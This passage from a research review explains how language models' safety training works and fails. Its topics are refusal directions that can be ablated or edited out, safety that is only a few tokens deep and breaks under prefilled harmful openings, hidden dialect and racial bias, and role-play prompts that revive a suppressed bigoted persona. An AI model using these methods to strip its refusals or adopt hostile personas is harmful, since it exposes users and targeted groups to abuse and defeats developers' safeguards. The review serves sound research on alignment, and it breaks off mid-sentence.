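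Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. These made up 6.9% of the improving neurons in GPT-2 medium. Another 50.9% point away from toxicity but have negative activations. A negative activation reverses a neuron's vector, so these neurons added a little toxicity, which DPO reduced. In Llama 3.1, each of the four combinations of direction and activation sign accounted for about a quarter of the improving neurons.

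Changing all four groups of neurons together came close to DPO's result or exceeded it. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this explanation, because the researchers left out neurons that had moved in the undesired direction. The intervention also made the models slightly worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Still, the four groups account for far more of the improvement than the toxic neurons do.

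Very small shifts can be enough to reduce toxicity if they affect many neurons. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of Llama 3.1's neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity, without training the model further. The average score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, again with some loss on the Wikipedia sentences.

The two teams differ about where the improvement comes from, but both found that the value vectors had barely changed. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them. Both teams think the KL penalty probably explains why the changes are so small, but this remains a hypothesis. The penalty applies to output probabilities, so it does not directly prevent large changes to the weights.

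These experiments concern toxic wording and do not test whether DPO weakens an association between a group and a trait, such as the one between Norlanders and theft. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons after training against biased content, but leave this for later research. The training data also contained no requests or refusals, and a chatbot's safety training depends heavily on both.

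### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just before the answer began. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each set of instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

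$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}).$$

This gave one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal without changing much else.

The researchers then tested chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When they used the subtraction worked out earlier to remove the component along $r$ at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply and the models gave harmful answers. When they added $r$ to the stream, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

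The researchers could also make the deletion permanent by editing the weights so that no layer writes along $r$. The edited models performed about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but their accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose topics include stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Arditi and colleagues point out that such questions are close to the material that models refuse.

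The effect of deleting the direction varied with the model and the system prompt. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79%. The edited Llama 2 70B gave them to 63% without its default system prompt and to 4% with it. Something besides this direction seems to have held back harmful answers in the Llama 2 models when the system prompt was present.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, with more refusals of harmful requests accompanied by more refusals of harmless ones. The researchers attribute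 this to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, along with features specific to each kind that shape how the model words its refusal.

In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages. These results are consistent with the original experiment, which showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in many models. But they mean that refusal is also represented elsewhere, so a developer who strengthened that one direction could leave other parts of the mechanism unchanged.

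### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues did not settle what their direction represents. They found it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it might represent harmfulness, with refusal as a consequence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

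A chat system adds a few formatting markers between the user's message and the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that leaving these markers out weakened refusal. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful instructions with the markers, but only 59% of the same instructions without them. They therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last marker.

The end of the instruction mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the last marker mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. The model's mistakes reveal this difference. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the last marker they resembled requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

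Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction at each position, again by subtracting averages. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated. Adding either one to the stream could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers could not use refusals alone to show that the directions do different things.

Researchers separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by asking the model a question. After a harmless instruction, they asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer was "No", which is also a typical way to start a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so the model treated the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". It made the model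 more likely to use the language of refusal without changing its judgement of the request.

The harmfulness and refusal signals also respond differently to training. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness signal for those instructions hardly changed. Some jailbreaks similarly lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Others, which use persuasion, sometimes lowered both.

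If harm detection and refusal are also separate for hateful requests, a chatbot may detect that a remark is an insult and still write it. Zhao and colleagues did not compare chat models with their base versions, so their work does not show how much of the harmfulness signal comes from pretraining. But a base model does need some ability to tell insults from ordinary remarks to predict how people react to each.

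Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. This fits the idea that refusals share a common core. A model may represent a racist joke and instructions for a burglary quite differently and still refuse both in much the same way.

### The first few tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. When they gave chat models 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 7B chat model started 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B started 96.7% with "I am unable".

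Even a base model looks safe when its answer begins with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

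To see whether developers' training had relied on this shortcut, the researchers compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers that another model had written. At each position $k$, they gave both versions the instruction $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and calculated

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

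the divergence between their predictions for the next token. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller later on. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions had become much closer to those of its base version.

Safety training that changes only how an answer begins can make a model look safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model begins to comply with a hateful request with probability 0.9 and, once it has begun, completes the hateful answer with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is 0.72. Training that lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, lowers the probability of the whole answer to 0.0008. But if something else supplies the compliant opening, the probability of a hateful continuation is still 0.8. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, chat models almost never gave harmful answers when they chose their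 own opening, but did so in over half of cases once enough tokens of a harmful answer were already in place.

The formula for preference training predicts much the same. Divide an answer into an opening $o$ and a continuation $c$. Once the opening is fixed, the ideal model chooses continuations in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, o)\, e^{r(x,o,c)/\beta}.$$

If every continuation of a compliant opening earns the same low reward, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model continues exactly as the original model would have. To change the later tokens, training would have to reward answers that start to comply and then refuse.

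Ordinary training rarely includes answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues explain that people who write examples for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally write them. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it does not learn to recover from one. An instruction to answer in character could have a related effect by making the standard refusal an unlikely first line.

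### Larger models and later training

Nearly all of these results come from old or small models. GPT-2 medium dates from 2019, and the models that Yang, Zhao and Qi and their colleagues examined have at most 8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion but warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary systems. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied their method to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are newer but still small. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

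Some of these findings are more likely than others to carry over to other models. The penalty formula does not depend on model size, so it applies wherever developers use such a penalty, although it describes only an ideal result. Pretrained machinery survived DPO in models from GPT-2 medium to Llama 3.1, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But the most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and only about 3% in Llama 3.1, so a neuron-level explanation may not transfer between models. The concentration of safety in the first tokens depends on the training method, which developers can change.

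Research on chat models has repeatedly found that further fine-tuning can undo safety training, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Plaut expected to find the same in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a database of medical records. Plaut's test tasks were mostly legitimate but carried risks. One was to increase a patient's medication, but the instructions didn't include the new dose. A careless agent guessed the dose, and a safer one asked for it.

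Plaut used DPO to train four open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, first for safety and then for helpfulness. To measure what survived, he compared them with models trained for safety alone and for helpfulness alone:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{both stages}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

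A value of 1 means the second stage removed none of the first stage's effect, and 0 means it reversed that effect completely. The average was 0.84. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the earlier gains in helpfulness.

The KL penalty, which held the models near their safety-trained versions in the second stage, does not by itself explain why they changed so little, because the first stage had an equally strong penalty and changed them much more. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be near a good solution for helpfulness, so the second stage has little to change. He has not ruled out that his helpfulness training worked badly.

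The experiment tested models well behind the best available, on only one set of tasks. It also measured caution with tools, which is a different skill from refusing to write bigoted text. All four models had already received safety training from their developers but scored poorly on these tasks at the start, so the earlier training had not carried over to the new setting. Plaut did not examine the models' internals, so the result does not show whether training in the experiment removed the careless behaviour or suppressed it in a lasting way.

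## Prejudice that remains without any role-play

Safety training concentrates on requests that people recognise as harmful, but prejudice can also shape an answer when nothing in the conversation mentions it. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied OpenAI's GPT-4, which looked almost free of prejudice on existing tests. When a question invited a guess based on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it did not have enough information. The researchers then wrote two tests with no questions about prejudice, and GPT-4 gave stereotyped answers on both.

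### Word pairs and small decisions

The word test adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the human version, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Researchers compare how fast people sort when a group shares a key with pleasant words and when it shares a key with unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with choices. Their prompt gives the model two words that stand for two groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of other words, such as "wedding" and "office". The model writes one of the two group words after each word on the list.

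Let $a$ and $b$ be the two names, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of words that stereotypes link to them. $N(a,A)$ is the number of words from $A$ that the model paired with $a$. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)} + \frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)} - 1.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no tendency. In one answer, GPT-4 divided seven humanities subjects and seven sciences between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, for a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for the maximum score of 1.

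Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, with 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average score was clearly above zero, and larger models tended to score higher. The words "black" and "dark" produced the strongest racial bias. African and Arab names produced weaker bias, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

In the decision test, the model makes a choice that looks harmless either way. In one item, it writes short profiles of a Black and a white job applicant, then recommends one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black applicant for the secretarial post. Overall, the eight models decided against the marginalised group more often than the 50% expected by chance, though the effect was smaller than in the word test. The models declined to answer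 only 20% of the time. Yet GPT-4 had treated groups almost equally on an older set of 70 yes-or-no decisions. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to their design, in which the model compares two people and the choice doesn't look socially sensitive.

The word test results may have another explanation. A model that has to put "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" may think it is being asked for the conventional answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT sorted a list between "Sara" and "John" and, when challenged, indicated that it had understood the prompt this way. This is only one exchange, and a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) suggests calling the test indirect instead of implicit, because it asks about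 attitudes in a roundabout way and doesn't establish that the response was automatic. This objection applies less to the decision test, because an employer who followed GPT-4's recommendations would disadvantage Black applicants however the model had understood the task.

### The same remark in two dialects

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) left out the group's name. They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and judge what each speaker is like. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…'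 tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word.

For an adjective $x$, the comparison comes down to

$$q(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English})}{P(x \mid \text{standard English})},$$

averaged over the texts. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.012 after one version and 0.010 after the other, $q$ would be $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$. Since the two versions mean the same, the difference has to come from the dialect.

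When the researchers openly asked GPT-4 about African Americans, it most favoured the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, it most favoured "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists have used a similar list of adjectives to survey Americans' stereotypes about African Americans since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any of those surveys had recorded.

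African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They linked its speakers less with jobs such as professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a remark by the defendant, unrelated to the crime. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the remark was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

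To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the questions were openly about African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect, a difference that could easily be chance. The two commercial models may differ in more than one step of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. But GPT-2 and two other models trained without human feedback had the same negative associations with the dialect, so feedback training cannot have created them.

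Hofmann and colleagues argue that the gap exists because people recognise open racism, so filters and annotators remove it, while few people notice prejudice against a dialect. A model could also learn contempt for speakers of African American English from parodies of the dialect in web text, even if the parodies never mention race.

### Dialect prejudice in newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old. In 2026 two teams repeated the experiment on newer models and found bias in the same direction, though its size and meaning were less certain.

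Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models, some base models and some trained to follow instructions. They used 260 remarks and adjectives that matter in housing, such as "reliable" and "messy". African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average and lowered that of positive ones by about 11%. When choosing a roommate, all ten models shifted towards the negative words.

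These shifts were only modestly larger than those the researchers got by changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Unfamiliar text may also simply confuse a model. Nigerian Pidgin, which the models predicted poorly, made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable, which no coherent stereotype would do. Confusion explains the results for African American English less well. The dialect also made both words in some pairs of opposites more probable, but the negative word rose more.

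In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the 2,019 tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three rated the standard versions more favourably. The gap generally widened when a model saw both versions at once, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' view that comparisons reveal bias that does not appear in separate judgements. A recruiter using a model to rank applicants would be asking for such comparisons.

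Naming the dialect did not reliably narrow the gap. In side-by-side ratings it widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model, and Kondapally and colleagues conclude that developers have not solved open bias either. This result conflicts less with Hofmann and colleagues than it appears to, because a label on a tweet names a way of writing, whereas Hofmann's open questions named a group of people. Some of the largest gaps were also for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A model rating the tweet itself could mark down non-standard spelling on those traits without judging the writer.

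Refusals seem to depend on explicit labels as well. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English.

### Aligned but blind

In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Bai and Hofmann, looked inside models for the reason. They used 9,232 prompts to compare the base version of Llama 3 70B with the chat version Meta made from it. In an implicit prompt, they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the corresponding explicit prompt, they asked how far it agreed that black goes with revolver and white with wallet. The researchers kept the two kinds of prompt as similar as they could in length, wording and word order.

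An unbiased model should hardly ever agree with the explicit prompts. The share of biased answers to them fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the chat model. On implicit prompts, an unbiased model would match the words at random and give the biased answer about 50% of the time. The base model linked "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time, and the chat model 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the chat model was reading "black" as a colour, so that nothing set off its safety training. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They first gave the model a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour, and noted the probability of each answer. Then they took the internal vector for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt, put it in place of the blank's vector,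 and noted the probabilities again. Averaged over the layers, their score is

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}},$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in an answer's probability. A positive score means that the copied vector pushed the answer towards colour.

The chat model's score for "black" and "white" was 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt stated that they were colours (0.189). When names typical of Black and white Americans replaced those words, the score was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the wording made it clear. The base model's score for "black" and "white" was −0.022, close to an even balance between colour and race.

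The researchers next tried to make the chat model interpret "black" and "white" as races. They recorded its vectors for the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them during the implicit prompts. The share of biased responses fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitution worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18, which suggests that the model determines the meaning of the words in its early layers.

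They also fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights on 431 examples that treat ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial. This reduced the biased share to 42.4% and also reduced explicit bias. But when they trained all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of questions on a separate bias test, up from 0.7%. Limiting the training to the early layers kept that figure to 3.7%.

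The substitution is good evidence that how the model reads the word affects its answer. The fine-tuning is harder to interpret because one of its examples describes employers enforcing workplace rules unequally between Black and white staff, so it may have taught the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of a word. The 8B chat model is also a poor stand-in for the 70B one, because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The claim that race awareness activates a safety mechanism in the larger model is therefore still a hypothesis.

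### A colour or a race

If the chat model treats "black" as a colour, its 91.4% result may not be about people at all. A model could learn to pair "black" with "guilty" just from English phrases such as "black mood", "blackmail" and "black market", and from the common use of white to stand for innocence.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This is a reasonable standard for a chatbot's answers, since a reader who sees "black" beside "revolver" can't inspect the model's vectors. But it measures how an answer may come across, so a high score does not prove that the model's weights encode a hostile association with Black people.

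The test with names is more direct evidence on this, because "DeShawn", unlike "black", is not also a colour. With names, the 70B chat model gave biased answers to only 38.5% of the implicit prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. If the model had linked the names to guilt and weapons as strongly as it linked "black" to them, and nothing had intervened, the figure should have been far above 50%. The model may have no strong association with the names, or it may have one and correct for it once it recognises race. There is some support for the second explanation, since a model with no association would score near 50%, and a score of 38.5% suggests that something is reducing the biased answers. But we can't tell from this score how the model would have answered without that influence.

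Other tests using names give weak results for race and strong ones for gender. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao team that separated harmfulness from refusal) gave six chat models ten names and two attributes, such as a good and a bad one, and asked them to choose a name for each attribute. For race, the models made the stereotyped choice 27% to 46% of the time. Random picks would produce that choice about 28% of the time if both names came from the full ten ($5/10 \times 5/9$), and 50% of the time if one name came from each group, so these scores are hardly evidence of racial bias. For men's and women's occupations, the models made the stereotyped choice 73% to 100% of the time, far above either baseline.

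The occupations came from official US employment figures, so part of that association is accurate. Associations with unambiguously named groups are more troubling. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used "transgender" and "cisgender" in Bai and colleagues' word test. The models showed no bias when asked openly, but in most cases they still paired the negative words with "transgender". That word has no second meaning that could hide the group from a safety mechanism, so ambiguity can explain the result for "black" but not implicit bias in general. Here, the indirect form of the task seems to be enough to draw out the bias.

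### Does alignment raise implicit bias?

*Aligned but Blind* claims that alignment, the training meant to bring a model into line with human values, amplifies implicit bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reached a milder conclusion after using DPO to train the 1- and 3-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.2 on human judgements of which answers are less harmful. They tested the models every 100 steps and found that explicit bias dropped almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

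The two experiments changed different things. Sun and colleagues compared a base model with Meta's finished chat model, which had been through all of its post-training, including lessons in following instructions. A base model may ignore or misread a word-matching task. If it guessed on about two thirds of the prompts and answered the remaining third as the chat model does, it would score

$$0.66 \times 50\% + 0.34 \times 91.4\% \approx 64.1\%,$$

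which is exactly what the base model scored. This calculation doesn't show that the base model was guessing, but it shows that better attention to instructions could produce the whole increase without any stronger association. Activation patching did find a change in how the 8B model reads "black", so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training, but only on very small models. They also tested larger base models and found that implicit bias rose with model size and the amount of pretraining text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had an implicit bias score of about 0.72, and the chat version averaged 0.68 across the six stereotypes, so post-training made little difference at that size. When asked openly, the base version agreed with only 3% of the stereotyped statements, so low explicit bias need not come from safety training.

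These results, together with Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, support the claim that preference training does little to reduce implicit bias. The evidence that alignment increases this bias comes from one ambiguous pair of words in one family of models.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to such models, using fifteen stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its reasoning model o3, switched reasoning on and off in Claude and Gemini, and prompted Llama to think step by step.

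| Model | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the most informative about what the weights contain. Its score fell by more than two thirds when the researchers changed its reasoning setting, so training cannot have removed the associations. Reasoning may help the model recognize that a list of names and jobs is a test of prejudice. Apsel and Jones also tried words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which usually appears near bad things, and "restore", which usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce those associations, which suggests that it counteracts stereotypes in particular. It helped least with words for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have so many other uses.

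*Silenced Biases* (2025) similarly finds that refusals conceal biases that remain in the activations of ten safety-trained models. The associations seem to come from pretraining, since they appear in base models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 405B.

These tests measure stereotypes, not hatred. A model that pairs "Ben" with "office" has learned a stereotype, possibly from writers with no ill will towards women. The tests do not involve writing abuse, so a high score does not predict that a model would insult women if a prompt got past its refusals. Abuse also requires the model to write as somebody who would say such things, and in these tests it answers as the ordinary assistant.

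## How an instruction to play a role changes who the model speaks as

One common explanation of role-play is that a chat model is already playing a part when it answers politely. On this view, pretraining teaches the model to write as many kinds of people, and post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. An instruction to speak as somebody else then makes the model write as a different character. Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, and a writer known as janus each described a version of this idea in 2022. Marks and colleagues named it the persona selection model in 2026 and don't claim that the idea was original to them.

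### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer something about whoever wrote the text so far, such as their beliefs and aims, and that these inferences shape what it writes. He illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each unsigned article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles.

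The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but its individual authors mostly do not, and the network learned to write like the individuals. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple probe identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large with no overlap, nobody could do better. The only unavoidable mistakes come from authors of the third type whose first five statements all happen to belong to the same set. That happens in 2 cases out of 32, so the best possible accuracy is

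$$1 - \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{32} \approx 0.98.$$

Andreas also tested whether this internal state affects what the network writes. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-authors, 89% of its articles contained only A-type statements.

Real text is messier, but he describes a similar result from 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its activation predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a very high or very low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. A writer's contempt for an ethnic group also helps to predict the next word, so training rewards a model for tracking it too, though neither experiment tested this.

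### One character among many

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by putting a short script before the conversation. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say next. But everything the user writes adds to the script or overrides it, so the user can move the chatbot into a very different role, deliberately or by accident.

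Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it does not settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object keeps its answers consistent with each other without choosing an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. In the same way, a conversation is compatible with a range of characters, and each new sentence narrows the range.

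Shanahan and colleagues accept that abuse drawn out by a jailbreak shows that a chatbot's underlying model can produce disagreeable characters. They don't think the abusive character is the base model's real nature, because they see the model's behaviour as "role-play all the way down". They are writing mainly about base models, however, so their argument leaves open how far post-training ties a chatbot to one character.

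According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, including its traits, preferences and beliefs. Those traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. For any training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations the example does not cover.

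### Training that changes the character

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this prediction. They trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that a person who would slip security holes into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

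A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. When the user in the training examples openly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, presumably because a helpful programmer would also supply what the user asked for. In another experiment, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

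According to Marks and colleagues, two other studies from 2025 found parts of this process inside models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They found that several features had become more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Of these, a feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest control over the bad behaviour, and they could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adding or subtracting it.

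The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This matters for hateful speech because web filters leave in a lot of journalism and fiction that quotes bigots, and because an opening quotation mark was one of the things that led base models to write abusive text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The feature seems to represent a kind of speaker that the model learned about before any safety training.

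Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, which they call persona vectors. Adding one of these vectors to the residual stream produces the trait. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training can all move the model along the same direction. This is good evidence for the persona account, but "evil" is a much broader trait than prejudice against one group. When the researchers broke its vector into smaller features, they found insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories among them. A model could become more insulting in general without drawing on any particular stereotype.

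### The prompt as evidence about the speaker

The simulation view becomes more precise if we treat the model's output as a mixture of speakers. Each speaker $i$ has a prior $w_i$, its share of the probability before there is any prompt, and would produce the text $x$ with probability $P_i(x)$. Once the model has read $x$, the probability that it is continuing the words of speaker $i$ is

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{w_i\,P_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x)}.$$

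The model then predicts the next words by averaging the predictions for each speaker, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, as did the probability of a hateful forum in the Norlander example.

Suppose that post-training has left a bigoted speaker with a prior of 0.001 and the polite assistant with the remaining 0.999. A user writes a role-play prompt that is 5,000 times as likely to come before the bigot's words as before the assistant's. The odds that the bigot is speaking become

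$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 5{,}000 \approx 5.0,$$

which is a probability of about 83%. If the bigoted speaker insults Norlanders in 80% of its answers and the assistant never does, the chance of an insult rises from less than one in a thousand to about two in three.

The developer trains the model further and cuts the prior probability of the bigot to 0.000001. The same prompt now gives odds of 0.005, so the bigot speaks only about 0.5% of the time, and anyone who tests the model with that prompt will think the problem is nearly solved. But a prompt that is five million times likelier under the bigot, a ratio a thousand times larger than the first prompt's, brings the probability back to 83%.

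Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so a prompt can supply a thousand times as much evidence without being much longer. Three sentences that are each 17 times more likely if the speaker is the bigot together give a factor of almost 5,000. Three more such sentences supply more than the extra factor of a thousand.

Only removal, which sets the prior to exactly zero, is safe, because zero times any number is still zero. Suppression just lowers the prior. The ideal solution of preference training with a KL penalty is suppression, since it leaves some probability on every answer the original model could give.

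### How long the prompt has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. For any behaviour, such as politeness, they suppose that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They then divide the model into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component and describe the second with three numbers:

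- $\alpha$ is its prior.
- $\gamma$ is a negative score that its average never exceeds, whatever the prompt.
- $\beta$ is the least evidence, on average, that each sentence drawn from it gives about which component wrote it. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a $\beta$ of 5 corresponds to a factor of about 150.

Under these assumptions, for any small positive number $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

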